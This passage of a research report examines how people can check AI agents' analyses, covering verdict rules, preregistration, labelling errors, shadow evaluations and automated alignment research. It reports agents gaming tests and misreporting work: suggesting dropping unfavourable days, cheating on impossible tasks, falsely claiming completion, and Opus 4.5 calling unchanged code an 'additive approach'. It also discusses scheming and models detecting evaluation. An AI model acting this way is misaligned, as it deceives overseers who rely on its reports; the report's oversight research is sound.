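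Bertran and colleagues also fixed the quantity. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed their agents' verdicts only modestly, while instructions to seek support for it changed them far more. In two of the three datasets, those instructions also lowered the p-values, which means they affected the design layer too, so an overseer needs to check both layers.

### Writing a verdict rule

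A *verdict rule* states, before anyone sees the results, which conclusion each possible result will lead to. The manager's rule could be:

- The main estimate is the percentage rise in sales in the shops with the lower price, minus the rise in the other shops, over all eight weeks and all 40 shops.
- If the whole 95% confidence interval is above 2%, the cut pays for itself and the chain extends it.
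- If the whole interval is below 2%, the cut does not pay for itself and the chain ends it.
- Any other result is inconclusive, and the chain runs another trial.
- Other models can only weaken the verdict. If more than two of the other eleven put the rise on the opposite side of 2%, the result is inconclusive.

The second trial's interval runs from 1% to 5%, so it is inconclusive. The agent's original headline of 4% is also inconclusive, because with a p-value of 0.03 its interval runs from about 0.4% to 7.6%. Its statistical significance was only evidence that the rise was above zero. If the manager finds the rule too cautious, she can use a narrower interval, such as an 80% interval, as long as she decides this before the trial.

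Some rules are much easier to satisfy than others. Codex sometimes accepted the hypothesis if either of two measures of immigration had a significant negative effect, and it used such rules more often when told to seek support. One of Claude Code's rules required significant effects on four of six outcomes. Suppose each test has a 2.5% chance of a false result in the predicted direction and a 50% chance of detecting a real effect. If the tests are independent, the rules compare like this:

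| Rule | Chance of "support" with no effect | Chance of "support" with a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| One test, chosen in advance | 2.5% | 50% |
| Either of two tests | 4.9% | 75% |
| At least four of six tests | Under 0.001% | 34% |

Tests on the same data usually overlap, which brings the rules closer together.

### What preregistration can do when reruns take minutes

*Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis and analysis plan in a dated registry, ideally before the data exist. It lets readers see whether the analyst changed the plan later. It constrains the conclusion only if the plan includes a verdict rule, and none of Codex's 20 plans under the neutral prompt had one.

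Preregistration gives much less protection when the data already exist. An agent can analyse a sales file in 15 minutes, so a producer could try a hundred models and then register the one that worked. The registration date would show only that the plan was older than the report. For the grinder, the manager can register the plan and the rule before the next eight weeks of sales, because nobody can search those data before they exist.

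Companies that run many experiments can also audit how people use their agents. Meta has an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, randomized comparisons of two versions of a product. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that some employees asked the agent to find any seven-day period with a significant result. In a number of sessions, the agent itself suggested dropping unfavourable days.

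Meta now audits completed sessions for searches for significance across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after seeing the results, and extensions of experiments whose results someone has already seen. Staff may explore freely when looking for a fault, but launch decisions should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed beforehand. Daley and colleagues give no figures on whether the audits have reduced false positives.

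### When an AI model labels the data

Many analyses now start with an AI model sorting text into categories, and its mistakes can change the conclusion even if every later step is sound. Suppose the manager wants to know whether customers complain more in the shops with the lower price. An AI model labels 1,000 reviews from each group of shops. In each group, 20% of the reviews really are complaints, and the model labels all of these correctly. But it also mislabels 8% of the non-complaints from the cheaper shops as complaints, perhaps because they contain jokes about the price, and only 2% of the non-complaints from the other shops.

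The complaint rates are 20% + 0.08 × 80% = 26.4% and 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 21.6%. The labels are 96% accurate overall, but the false difference has a p-value of about 0.01. More reviews would make the p-value smaller without correcting the error. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that estimates are biased when labelling errors are related to the variables in the regression. If the errors were equally common in both groups, they would tend to hide real differences instead.

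Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this matters. They tested 2,361 hypotheses from 37 labelling tasks, first with human labels and then with labels from 18 AI models, and counted how often the conclusions differed:

| Model | False positives | Missed effects | Significant in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
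| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for cases with no significant difference and one for cases with a significant difference. The larger models missed fewer effects but produced just as many false positives.

Errors were most common near the threshold for significance, where the false-positive rate approached 70%. Some of these are hardly errors. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and AI labels give 0.04, only the second result is significant, although the evidence is almost the same.

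The models are old now, but newer ones still disagree about labels. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same company earnings calls. If the models disagreed because a call was ambiguous, investors and analysts should have disagreed more about it too, but there was no significant relationship between the models' disagreement and theirs.

Human labels help avoid false positives. Baumann and colleagues found a false-positive rate of around 10% when using only 100 human labels and no AI labels. Statistical methods that use human labels to correct the AI's errors reduced false positives to as little as 5%, but missed many more real effects. The manager can also ask someone to label 250 random reviews from each group without seeing the AI's labels. About 200 in each group would not be complaints, and the AI would have mislabelled about 16 of those as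 complaints in one group and 4 in the other.

### Preregistering for the next model

An analyst can also search for the AI model and prompt that give the desired answer. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive this way for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because the analyst can try every available model before registering.

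Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing in advance to use a model that hasn't been released yet. The analyst settles the prompt and settings on current models, then registers them along with the statistical test and precise criteria for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released after registration. In their study, the median wait for that model was about ten days.

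They tested this on two tasks with no real effect. One asked models which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when the right answer was none. The other asked which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the later day had fewer about half the time. Of the combinations of model and prompt that produced a false effect, 73.9% on the first task and 72.7% on the second did not produce one with the next model. In the researchers' own preregistered test, 6 of 7 failed.

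The diary result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the later day at least 53% of the time. With 100 diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach that threshold 31% of the time. Many of the false effects may therefore have been luck, which any new test would expose. The commitment is still useful because four of the six models released later produced a false effect with at least one prompt, so an analyst could have waited for a newer model and searched again.

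This method suits analyses in which an AI model does the measuring. It would not help with the grinder trial, because a new model would analyse the same 40 shops, including any fluke in their sales.

### Tracing claims back to the data

To check a finished report, the manager or a colleague can list its factual claims, one per line, and trace them like this:

1. From conclusion to estimate. Apply the verdict rule to the main estimate without reading the agent's interpretation.
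2. From estimate to output. Find the number in the saved output and confirm that it comes from the right run, outcome and group of shops. Meta's agent enforces part of this automatically, because its report tool rejects any table or figure that doesn't link to the output of an analysis tool.
3. From output to code. Run the code again from the original files and compare the results. A written description of the method is a poor substitute. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents matched published estimates exactly once they had the original code, but almost never from the methods text alone.
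4. From code to data. Pick some original records, work out by hand what each variable should be, and compare the answers with the agent's dataset.

The last step catches errors that are not visible in the output. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) describes survey data prepared by a weak AI model, Ministral 3 14B. The scripts ran without warnings and the data looked plausible, but a recoding error changed one estimated income difference from −£38.64 to £10.60. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the error. Data prepared by the best model tested reproduced every regression coefficient.

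The manager should check every claim that her decision depends on, and she can check a random sample of the rest. The formula for errors in a chain of spreadsheet cells, 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, also gives the chance that *n* randomly chosen claims include a wrong one. If 5% of claims are wrong, checking 20 finds at least one 64% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding one, she needs to check 59. If only 1% are wrong, she needs to check 299. A short report needs slightly fewer checks than the formula gives. If 10 of 200 claims are wrong, checking 51 is enough.

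These figures assume that the checker recognises every wrong claim. If the checker catches only 60% of them, as people inspecting spreadsheets do, 20 checks would have a 46% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would take 99 checks. When a check finds an error, the manager should next look at every other number from the same script.

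## Designing an evaluation that detects apparent rigor

Tracing claims can expose a flaw in one report. A company that plans to act on hundreds of an agent's reports also needs an evaluation that measures, on the same questions, how much accuracy and overseers' confidence each rise as the reports become more elaborate.

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring both. It gave AI models 500 tasks about where AI research was heading, such as picking the direction most likely to gain momentum. The models could use only information from before a cutoff date. The study scored their answers against papers that came out later, and also estimated how persuasive a reviewer would find each answer. The table compares each of four models answering directly with the average of three research agents built on that model. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

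| Model | Match with later research, direct | Same, agents | Persuasiveness, direct | Same, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.642 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.619 | 0.641 | 0.688 | 0.744 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.586 | 0.640 | 0.503 | 0.562 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.601 | 0.636 |

The agents' answers were more persuasive with all four models. They were also clearly more accurate with GLM-4.6 but hardly more accurate with Gemini-3, where the added persuasiveness looks like apparent rigor.

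The agents often cited relevant papers but made the wrong decision based on them. Answers with this fault scored much lower on accuracy but not consistently lower on persuasiveness. When Tian and colleagues made the agents check the step from evidence to decision, accuracy improved by 0.028.

The persuasiveness and accuracy scores don't share a scale, so comparing them can't show how far confidence exceeded accuracy. The persuasiveness score also came from a statistical model trained on human ratings of 1,200 answers. An evaluation for overseers should instead ask real overseers how likely each answer is to be right.

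### Why final answers and quality scores miss it

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked an AI agent which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) after deleting that gene from the dataset. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer because it was "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

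Zhang and Li then took 18 questions from the same benchmark and made versions of the data in which the evidence for the right answer was missing or pointed to a different answer. Agents running Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, but still answered 83% correctly with no data. In just 41% of cases, the agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Hiding the genes' names raised the share of runs in which agents followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, so the agents had probably been relying on prior knowledge over the data.

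The 41% may be too harsh, because Zhang and Li gave credit only for following the reversed evidence. A good biologist who saw data contradicting a textbook fact might instead suspect a mix-up in the files and say so. Still, the result matters for questions whose answers aren't in any textbook. An agent that scores 95% partly from memory could do far worse on a question about the price of a coffee grinder, and its report would describe the same careful analysis in both cases.

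Assessing the agent's reasoning directly, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) recommends, can catch some mistakes but doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and Li point out that two agents could take identical steps on the original data and respond differently when the data change. A judge who sees only the original run has to give both the same score.

Quality scores don't measure how often readers believe a flawed analysis. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on real tasks from their research group, Epoch AI, using the standards they apply to staff. The best two models met 65% of the criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The graders knew the work well enough to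 recognise the mistake, but their score doesn't measure how many managers would have believed the finding.

### Questions with known answers

To score accuracy, the organisers need questions whose answers they know and the agent doesn't. Null data are the simplest source, and they expose false positives like those Gunsilius and colleagues found. But an agent that always reported "no effect" would get a perfect score on null data, so the organisers should mix in data with planted effects of known size.

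If the organisers plant a 3% increase in sales in 20 shops, random variation may hide it so well that even a sound analysis finds nothing. They can score the agent against the planted 3% or against what a sound analysis of the same data would conclude. The planted figure suits an average over many datasets, while comparison with a sound analysis is fairer for a single dataset.

Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, took the second approach to train an AI model in statistical testing. They generated 8,642 artificial tasks with no effect, a borderline effect or a medium one, and ran the appropriate test on each dataset to get the answer. The reward depended mostly on how close the model's p-value was to the right one. They converted each p-value to a number of standard deviations, *z*, and calculated

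exp(−|*z* reported − *z* correct|)

If the correct p-value is 0.20 (*z* = 1.28) and the model reports 0.03 (*z* = 2.17), it scores 0.41 out of 1. The remaining 10% of the reward was for reaching the right conclusion. The model earned nothing for a persuasive explanation, unlike models that developers train on human approval.

P-Bench is a set of 425 tasks built from real data in economics, biology and medicine. The agent receives a question and a dataset, some of which contain traps, and has to choose the statistical test itself. In one cancer task, a few extreme values make the number of mutations appear strongly linked to the purity of the tumour sample. GPT-5.4 identified the extreme values but still fitted an ordinary regression and reported a significant link. A test that uses only the ranking of the values finds no significant link. The trained model, which is small enough for a hospital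 to run on its own computers, did better overall on P-Bench than GPT-5.4, although newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4.

P-Bench is a good way to assess whether a statistical procedure is valid. Its answers come from published analyses that experts checked, so an agent that uses a different but defensible test could lose marks. Answer keys can also be wrong. Zhang and Li found 22 questions in their benchmark that could be answered from the supplied data, and the data did not support the official answer to four of them.

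In *Unsatz* (2026), agents investigate artificial worlds and must write a program that captures the mechanism behind the data, not just report a p-value. The researchers then give that program to an agent in a second world with the same mechanism and in a control world with a different one. A program that captures the mechanism should help only in the second world. In 35 studies, agents with the program solved the second world six times, and agents without it four times. In the control world, the counts were zero and one. These counts are too small to show that the programs helped, but the control world helps guard against crediting an agent for general experience.

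Planting errors in a report tests its reviewers. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) used AI models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, with each error serious enough to invalidate a main claim. The 713 pairs of papers and errors test whether an AI reviewer can find the error and say where it is. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) cite controlled trials in which human reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and training helped little.

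The test needs sound papers as well as flawed ones, because a reviewer who called every paper flawed would catch every planted error. Even a published paper may contain errors that nobody planted, and a reviewer who finds one deserves credit. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones an agent makes naturally, so a better collection would include confirmed errors from agents' own reports.

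Grading reports against later outcomes avoids most of these difficulties because nobody knows the answer when the agent writes its report, but it requires waiting. Tian and colleagues avoided the wait by using past cutoff dates, which meant a model might already know what happened next. To check for this, they searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 for names that appeared only after the cutoff. They found 117 possible cases and judged that none was a leak. Another weakness is that their answer key reflects the research people later pursued, which was not necessarily the research they should have pursued.

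### Shadow evaluations

Unpublished research can also supply the answers for an evaluation. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a team led from Princeton University gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing for a leading conference. The team calls this method a *shadow evaluation*. The agents could not find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

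The first question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The second was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was designed to handle. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the AI model, plus further credit for experiments. The team fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice on the research.

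The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results were known, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and seven expected them to cherry-pick results. But the team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion.

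Even so, the original authors firmly rejected both papers. The team identified five failures:

- Poor judgment of what counts as good research. The agents relied on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed a new design.
- Too little backtracking. One agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never changed course again, with 110 hours left.
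- Poor use of resources. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent.
- Drifting from instructions. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers broke the page limit.

Revising in response to criticism can make an analysis more elaborate without improving it. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. The agents kept revising, and their papers became more thorough about less important findings.

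Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. If agents succeeded on 78% of such questions, they would still fail both about 5% of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team discloses that some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. This makes a fault in the original software a less likely explanation, but the evidence still covers only two questions.

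Google's ScientistTwo, which used the same model, Opus 4.8, for its coding and experiments, did much better on other tasks. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers about as highly as accepted papers written by people. But ScientistTwo's problems came with a program that scored each attempt, while the shadow evaluations used open-ended questions.

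The graders in a shadow evaluation are probably the hardest people to fool on that question, so they judge accuracy well but are poor stand-ins for an ordinary overseer. The organisers could also give the same papers to reviewers who know the field but haven't studied the question. If those reviewers accepted papers that the original authors rejected, and did so more often for the longer versions, that would be evidence of apparent rigor.

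### An experiment on overseers

The most direct test is to give overseers correct and incorrect reports, each in a simple and an elaborate version. Suppose the coffee-grinder chain wants to test its managers. It collects datasets with known answers and prepares a correct and an incorrect report on each. It then produces two versions of every report, with the same main estimate and conclusion. One is two paragraphs long, and the other is forty pages long and includes the extra models, checks and explanations that the agent normally writes. A check that reveals the mistake should stay in, because it may help the reader.

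Each manager sees only one report on any dataset, chosen at random. She states the probability that its conclusion is right, then accepts or rejects it. The results might look like this:

| Share of reports accepted | Simple | Elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 70% | 75% |
| Incorrect reports | 30% | 45% |

The most worrying number is the rise in false acceptance from 30% to 45%. The number of judgments per group needed to detect it is

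(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The experiment needs 160 judgments in each of the four groups, or 640 in total.

The experiment needs more judgments if each manager judges several reports, because a lenient manager will tend to accept all of them. If judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 and each manager judges four incorrect reports of the same kind, each group needs 160 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 256 judgments, from 64 managers. Giving every manager some simple and some elaborate reports largely cancels out differences in leniency, but they may then guess what the experiment is about.

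The experiment also needs enough different reports. Suppose the simple and elaborate reports cover different datasets, and judgments of the same report have a correlation of 0.1. Ten reports per group then can't give more information than 100 independent judgments, however many managers read them. Using a simple and an elaborate version of each report avoids much of this problem.

Managers who accept more incorrect reports may be accepting more reports of every kind, without having become worse at telling correct reports from incorrect ones. In the table, elaboration raised acceptance by 15 points for incorrect reports and by 5 points for correct ones. Detecting the 10-point difference between those increases takes about 670 judgments per group. Studying stated probabilities takes fewer judgments. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points across judgments, about 100 per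 group are enough to detect a 10-point rise in confidence.

This experiment fixes the number of correct reports, so it can't show whether elaboration makes the agent more accurate. The organisers have to measure that separately, by having the agent answer the same questions in a simple and an elaborate way. Both results affect how often the chain acts on a wrong answer:

| | Agent's accuracy | Accepted reports that are wrong |
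|---|---|---|
| Simple reports | 60% | 22% |
| Elaborate reports, no more accurate | 60% | 29% |
| Elaborate reports, more accurate | 70% | 20% |

In the last row, managers accept incorrect reports more readily than before, but the chain makes slightly fewer mistakes per accepted report because the agent produces fewer incorrect ones. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 350 questions per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

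### Testing safety researchers

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a similar test for AI safety researchers. Some AI companies hope AI systems will do much of this research, which people would then have to judge. The test would give a group of safety researchers faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them which are faulty. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they will probably miss subtle ones too.

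The proposal's author now says, without explaining why, that it "mostly doesn't work in its current form", but thinks something similar may be worth trying. One difficulty is that catching simple flaws would be little evidence that participants could catch the subtle flaws that matter most, although missing simple ones would be alarming. People who know they are being tested also look harder than they would in their ordinary work. Safety researchers are also scarce, and by the calculation for managers, even a test with only faulty outputs could need 128 of them.

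The test would still be more informative if it included sound outputs and had a simple and an elaborate version of each output. Organisers could get researchers' consent in advance, then mix a few cases whose soundness is already known into the researchers' normal reviewing and build up the sample over a year.

### AI reviewers as judges

Companies will probably rely heavily on AI reviewers, since they are much cheaper than experts. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five runs in which AI agents chose a question, studied it and wrote a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed each draft with access to the full records and reran the analysis.

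In one study, the agent claimed that numerical summaries of satellite images helped match similar wetlands. The reviewer noticed that shuffled summaries had changed the results about as much as the real ones. The agent had written a rule for this situation beforehand but did not apply it when writing the abstract. It withdrew the claim after the review.

Two other AI reviewers saw only the final papers and disagreed about their quality. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10 and judged all of them good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1 and was sure about workshop quality in only three of its ten reviews. Access to the records probably helped Opus 5.5, but this comparison isn't proof, because the reviewers were different models and read different drafts. Nobody checked the reviews against human decisions.

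AI reviewers therefore need the same test as managers, with correct and incorrect reports in simple and elaborate versions. A high rejection rate doesn't show that a reviewer can tell correct reports from incorrect ones. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it would have rejected good ones too. Zhang and Li found that AI judges sometimes reward answers that ignore changed evidence, so the test should include a few reports whose data no longer support the conclusion.

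An organiser can collect thousands of AI judgments in an afternoon, but they are far from independent. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. If the errors of *n* judges have a correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes, so the correlation in the nine-judge panel was about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 votes. Adding a human reviewer, or an AI reviewer with access to the logs, would probably help more than a tenth judge that reads the same report.

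### Leaks, suspicion and training to the test

An agent can find the answer in places the organisers forgot to check. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent worked out from a file name left inside a compressed file that they had swapped some data. Their data files also contained summaries calculated before the swap. They now pass every version, including the original, through the same program so that only the evidence differs. It also helps to run the agent without any data, to see how many questions it can answer from memory or by elimination.

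A capable agent may also suspect that it is being tested and work more carefully than usual. The shadow evaluation team told its agents that they were being evaluated, partly because it thinks it is becoming infeasible to hide this from capable models. The results may therefore overstate how careful the agents are in ordinary work. A company can look for this effect by comparing an agent's test results with a random sample of its everyday reports that someone has checked thoroughly. If the everyday reports contain many more errors on tasks of similar difficulty, the test overstates the agent's reliability.

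Agents and their developers can also fit the test too closely. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), AI coding agents tuned their solutions on data from 2006 and improved on held-out data from the same year, but only a third of the gain remained on data from 2007. Testing on held-out data from the same year therefore missed most of the overfitting.

Organisers should keep some questions private and replace them regularly. They should also avoid training the agent on the overseers' judgments, because training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

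### How quickly the findings expire

Results about what agents cannot do go out of date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, scored 10% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. They recommend recording the model and date with every limitation, and treating the limitation as evidence about that model alone until someone repeats the test. This is sound advice for the shadow evaluations, although a much higher score on well-defined tasks doesn't show that newer agents have learnt to abandon a bad idea.

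Repeating a test may soon be impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports on a study that named 15 models and finished its measurements in June 2026. By mid-August, ten of those models were no longer available. Organisers should save every report and log so that new reviewers can at least judge the old outputs.

Age alone does not make a result wrong. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a new model may perform much like the old one on some tasks and far better on others, and that findings about people may stay informative for longer. Managers will probably still trust forty pages more than two paragraphs after the next release, but how often this misleads them could change, because it depends on how many errors the new model makes and how hard they are to spot in its reports.

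Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that evidence of a capability lasts longer than evidence of a limitation, because later models build on the capability. That may be true of agents, but it may not be true of the people who check them. If managers caught 70% of incorrect reports from last year's agent, they might catch fewer from an agent that makes subtler mistakes. A company that changes its agent should rerun at least the part of the experiment with incorrect reports, using mistakes the new agent actually made.

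## Judging AI research when no answer key exists

A company can test how well its managers judge an agent's reports if it has some questions with known answers. AI developers have no known answer to check against when they ask whether their next AI system is safe to release, and if they release a dangerous one, they may find out too late.

Some developers plan to have AI agents do much of the research used to decide whether an AI system is safe to release. This research is part of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could lead people to confidently release a dangerous system, even if no agent tries to deceive them.

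Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a chain. Today's agents and human researchers study the next model and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the model is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is reassuring enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps to assess its successor, with people doing less of the work each time.

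### The argument

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming. They also set aside the possibility that the research finds no solution, because people would then know that they had failed. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can safely measure whether a powerful AI would do serious harm, because that would mean giving it the chance. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Deciding what these imply about the real system is a *fuzzy task*, one without clear criteria for a right answer.
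2. On some fuzzy tasks, people's judgement is wrong in consistent ways. Agents that learn from people's approval will therefore make errors that people tend not to notice.
3. Most sciences correct such errors in time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments and theory made them give it up. A developer that releases a dangerous AI may not get a second try.
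4. Agents' errors will probably be harder to spot than human researchers' errors.
5. Even if every study states its own uncertainty correctly, the studies may share weaknesses. Anyone who combines them as if they were independent will be overconfident.

### How easily people would miss the errors

The final judgement clearly lacks an answer key, but it is much less clear how often people would miss a serious error. In the shadow evaluations, experts firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, but they had spent months on the same questions. The reviewers in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* had not spent months on the questions they were judging, and any two of them agreed on only about 60% of the analyses.

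Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and 29% of the time GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished. These figures show that agents can produce misleading work when they cannot succeed, but not that people would miss it, since the testers knew that the tasks were impossible.

Several things could make agents' errors harder to find. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Agents also write faster than people can review, and their arguments may one day use concepts that people cannot follow. An agent may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

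No one has compared how many errors survive review in AI and human alignment research. One advantage of agents is that a reviewer can read an agent's complete log and rerun the agent from the start. A reviewer who thinks to check for the file-name problem can also find every case with a one-line search.

The lack of a second try matters most for the first system that could do irreversible harm. Developers can still learn about milder faults from models already in use.

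*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, describes one researcher's experience, that of Ryan Greenblatt, with AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they tested the old code, and the agent described the result in its summary as an "additive approach".

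Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but the first agent's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the work was done. Reviewers' ratings could be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for. Asking the agent directly whether it had followed the full instructions also worked surprisingly well, because when Greenblatt did this, the agent typically admitted at once that it had not.

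Greenblatt often left agents to work alone on tasks near the limit of their ability, where these problems are most common. Newer models have since replaced both versions, and the shadow evaluations, which used Opus 4.8, found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year. But he expected something similar to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work, and judging whether an AI is safe is such a task.

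### Ten studies with the weight of two

Ten papers could each suggest that the next model is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that all ten might depend on the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

The formula for a panel of AI judges applies to studies too. Suppose each of *n* studies has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then divides by *n*²:

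[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *m* independent studies would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ten studies and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred such studies are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and adding more can never raise *m* above 2.

Correlated errors can greatly change a safety assessment. Suppose an overseer starts with a 1 in 5 chance that the model is scheming, so the odds that it is not are 4 to 1, and each study on its own would double those odds. Ten independent studies would multiply them by 2^10, to 4,096 to 1. If the studies' errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the ten studies would multiply the odds by only 2^1.8, or about 3.5, to roughly 14 to 1.

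| Correlation between errors | Ten studies count as | A hundred count as | Chance of scheming after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 1 in 155 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1 in 15 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 in 10 |

Nobody knows which row describes AI-written alignment research. The correlation of about 0.44 among nine AI judges came from a different task. Human researchers have this problem too, because they share assumptions and methods, but agents built on the same model probably have more in common than people do.

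An overseer who knows about a correlation can allow for it. Correlations that nobody has noticed, or that appear suddenly, are more dangerous. If the new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it could not fails at the same time.

A single correlation figure is also a poor way to describe a shared assumption. Suppose that, after reading all ten papers, the overseer still sees a 10% chance that their common theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers are worthless and the chance of scheming is still 1 in 5. The overall chance of scheming is therefore at least 10% × 20% = 2%, or 1 in 50, however many more papers the agents write using the same theory.

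### Failures that agents can measure

Some alignment research has something like an answer key. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for better training methods for up to 48 hours. An agent described each method in a short paper before seeing any result, then used the method to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model, and the agents never saw the test questions.

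For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test they had not been working towards. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced safety researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' scores was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

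Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

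The agents' methods became more complex during each run, and their scores rose too. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Later methods probably did better for reasons other than complexity, such as what the agents had learnt from earlier attempts.

The details of the study reveal several weaknesses:

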